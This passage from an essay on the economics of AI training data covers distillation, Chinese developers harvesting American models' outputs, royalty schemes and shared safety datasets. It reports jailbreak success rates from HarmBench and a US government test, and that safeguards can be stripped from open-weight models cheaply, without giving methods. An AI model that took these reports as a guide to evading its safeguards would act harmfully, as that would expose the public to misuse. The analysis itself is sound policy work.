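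Mercor, by contrast, is seeking more Chinese customers. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that about 2% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China, and that it plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to find more customers there, including Chinese developers. A ban on such sales would push Chinese developers towards domestic vendors. If those vendors pad their orders, Chinese models could be trained on worse safety data as well as worse programming data.

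### Copying the leader's model

A developer can also avoid much of the cost through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The developer sends many questions to a leading firm's model and trains its own model on the answers, which reflect the ratings, rubrics and demonstrations that the leading firm paid for.

The saving is enormous. Suppose the follower collects a million answers averaging 1,000 tokens:

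- 1 million answers × 1,000 tokens = 1 billion tokens
- 1,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $15,000
- 1 billion tokens × 0.75 words per token = 750 million words
- 750 million words at the expert rate of $260,000 per million = $195 million

The copy is worse than the original data because it includes the leader's mistakes, and the follower can't learn much from it that the leader hasn't already learned. Most followers can accept this because they don't need to be ahead of the leader.

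Leading developers generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. A joint investigation published in November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reports that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. It attributes much of China's apparent progress to this. The committees recommend that American developers share information about such attempts and strengthen their defences, and that the government penalise those responsible.

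Distillation may explain less of the progress than the committees think. According to EconoTimes, SemiAnalysis believes that RL environments bought from Surge played a major role in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Kulikova (2026) reports that in December 2026 the founders of Micro1 and Scale criticised Mercor, a rival American data company, for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, Kulikova also reports.

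Distillation copies the leader's safety behavior only if the follower collects examples of it. A developer that collects only programming answers gets programming ability. To copy the leader's caution as well, it would have to send harmful requests and keep the refusals. At 300 tokens each, 100,000 refusals would cost $450, but sending that many harmful requests would probably get an ordinary account suspended.

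A successful crackdown would therefore protect the leading firms' incentive to pay for good data. But it would also raise the cost of training capable and cautious models for everyone else, including careful developers who use a stronger model to write or label their safety examples.

### Do poorer developers release less safe models?

In the Apertus team's HarmBench results from October 2026, the richer developer didn't always have the safer model, though we would expect it to if data costs kept safety out of reach for poorer developers. Attacks succeeded less often against the larger Apertus, which Swiss universities built, than against Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, a much richer organisation. Part of that advantage may be due to age, since Llama 3.3 was almost two years old by then. Among small models, however, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B resisted attacks far better than Apertus.

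Comparisons between Chinese open models and leading American ones have shown a larger gap. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The Center is part of a government that wants American models to outcompete Chinese ones, and DeepSeek has released newer models since, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the choice of test.

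The price of data doesn't explain it well. If the six largest Chinese developers together spend $500 million a year with American vendors, they average about $83 million each. One percent of that would buy 640,000 comparisons from crowd workers at $1.30 each, more than six times as many safety examples as Meta used in its largest test for Llama 2. DeepSeek may spend less than the average, but even 100,000 comparisons would cost only $130,000. These developers buy a lot of human data and seem to use most of it to make their models more capable.

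Publishing a model's weights, the parameters that anyone can download and alter, probably matters more. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that people can strip the safeguards from an open model for a few thousand dollars of computing. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore gets less protection from each dollar it spends training the model to refuse harmful requests. One that keeps its model on its own servers can also watch for misuse and block accounts.

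The committee's main example is the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. An American developer found that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu published the weights anyway. More safety data would not have made the release much safer, but filtering the pretraining text might have helped if filtering works against hacking as it does for biology.

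Cheap models can still put pressure on careful developers. The committee found that American companies are adopting Chinese open models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere as examples. But the committee lists state investment, subsidised computing and a willingness to run heavy losses among the causes of the price difference, and any saving on safety data would be tiny compared with those.

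Poorer developers are at a disadvantage in hiring safety researchers. Twenty researchers at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, more than the low estimate for data. A free dataset can't replace these researchers, and cheaper annotation wouldn't reduce their pay.

### Which remedies would help whom?

Most proposals for paying authors aim at fairness to authors, and their effect on competition depends on how developers pay. Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge the objection that compulsory payment could reinforce monopolies, which the royalties they suggest would partly answer. Here is how a flat fee of $10 million and a royalty of 1% would affect the two invented firms:

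| | Small firm | Large firm | Authors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $10 million (50% of revenue) | $10 million (0.5%) | $20 million |
| Royalty | $200,000 (1%) | $20 million (1%) | $20.2 million |

The writers receive almost the same total either way, but the small firm stays in business only under the royalty. A developer that gives its model away, as the Swiss universities do, might pay nothing. The Internet Licensing Collective's fees already depend on revenue, but publishers don't have to join.

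India has considered making such a system compulsory. In December 2025, a government committee proposed a single licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully obtained, in return for a share of the revenue from the finished model. Authors could not refuse, a government-appointed body would set the rate, and a central organisation would collect the money. This would spare start-ups from negotiating with thousands of publishers, which would help them much more than it would help Google. It would be a poor deal for authors who object to training at any price, and like other statutory licences it would do little to change the alignment tax.

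Public datasets of ordinary text have a similar limit. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that free collections hold down the prices private owners can charge, which helps every buyer. A government that paid to digitise its medical archives would do more for a small developer than for one that already licenses medical journals, but it would help a careless small developer as much as a careful one.

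Shared safety data would reduce the tax itself, because a developer with no interest in safety has no use for it. Having experts make 100,000 comparisons would cost about $2.15 million, less than half of what each hypothetical firm spends on safety data. If a government or a group of developers paid for the data and published it, later developers would avoid the fixed cost. But the sponsor would have to keep paying for updates, since new models fail in new ways, and attackers could study the published examples.

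Leading developers may help small ones most by sharing prompts, rubrics and tests rather than finished answers. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, most of the methods drew on the model's own answers, which no outside dataset can contain. A small developer with good prompts and a reliable grader could generate such answers from its own model for little more than the cost of computing. Leading developers already have this material, and publishing the parts that don't help attackers would give away very little of their products' advantage over rivals.
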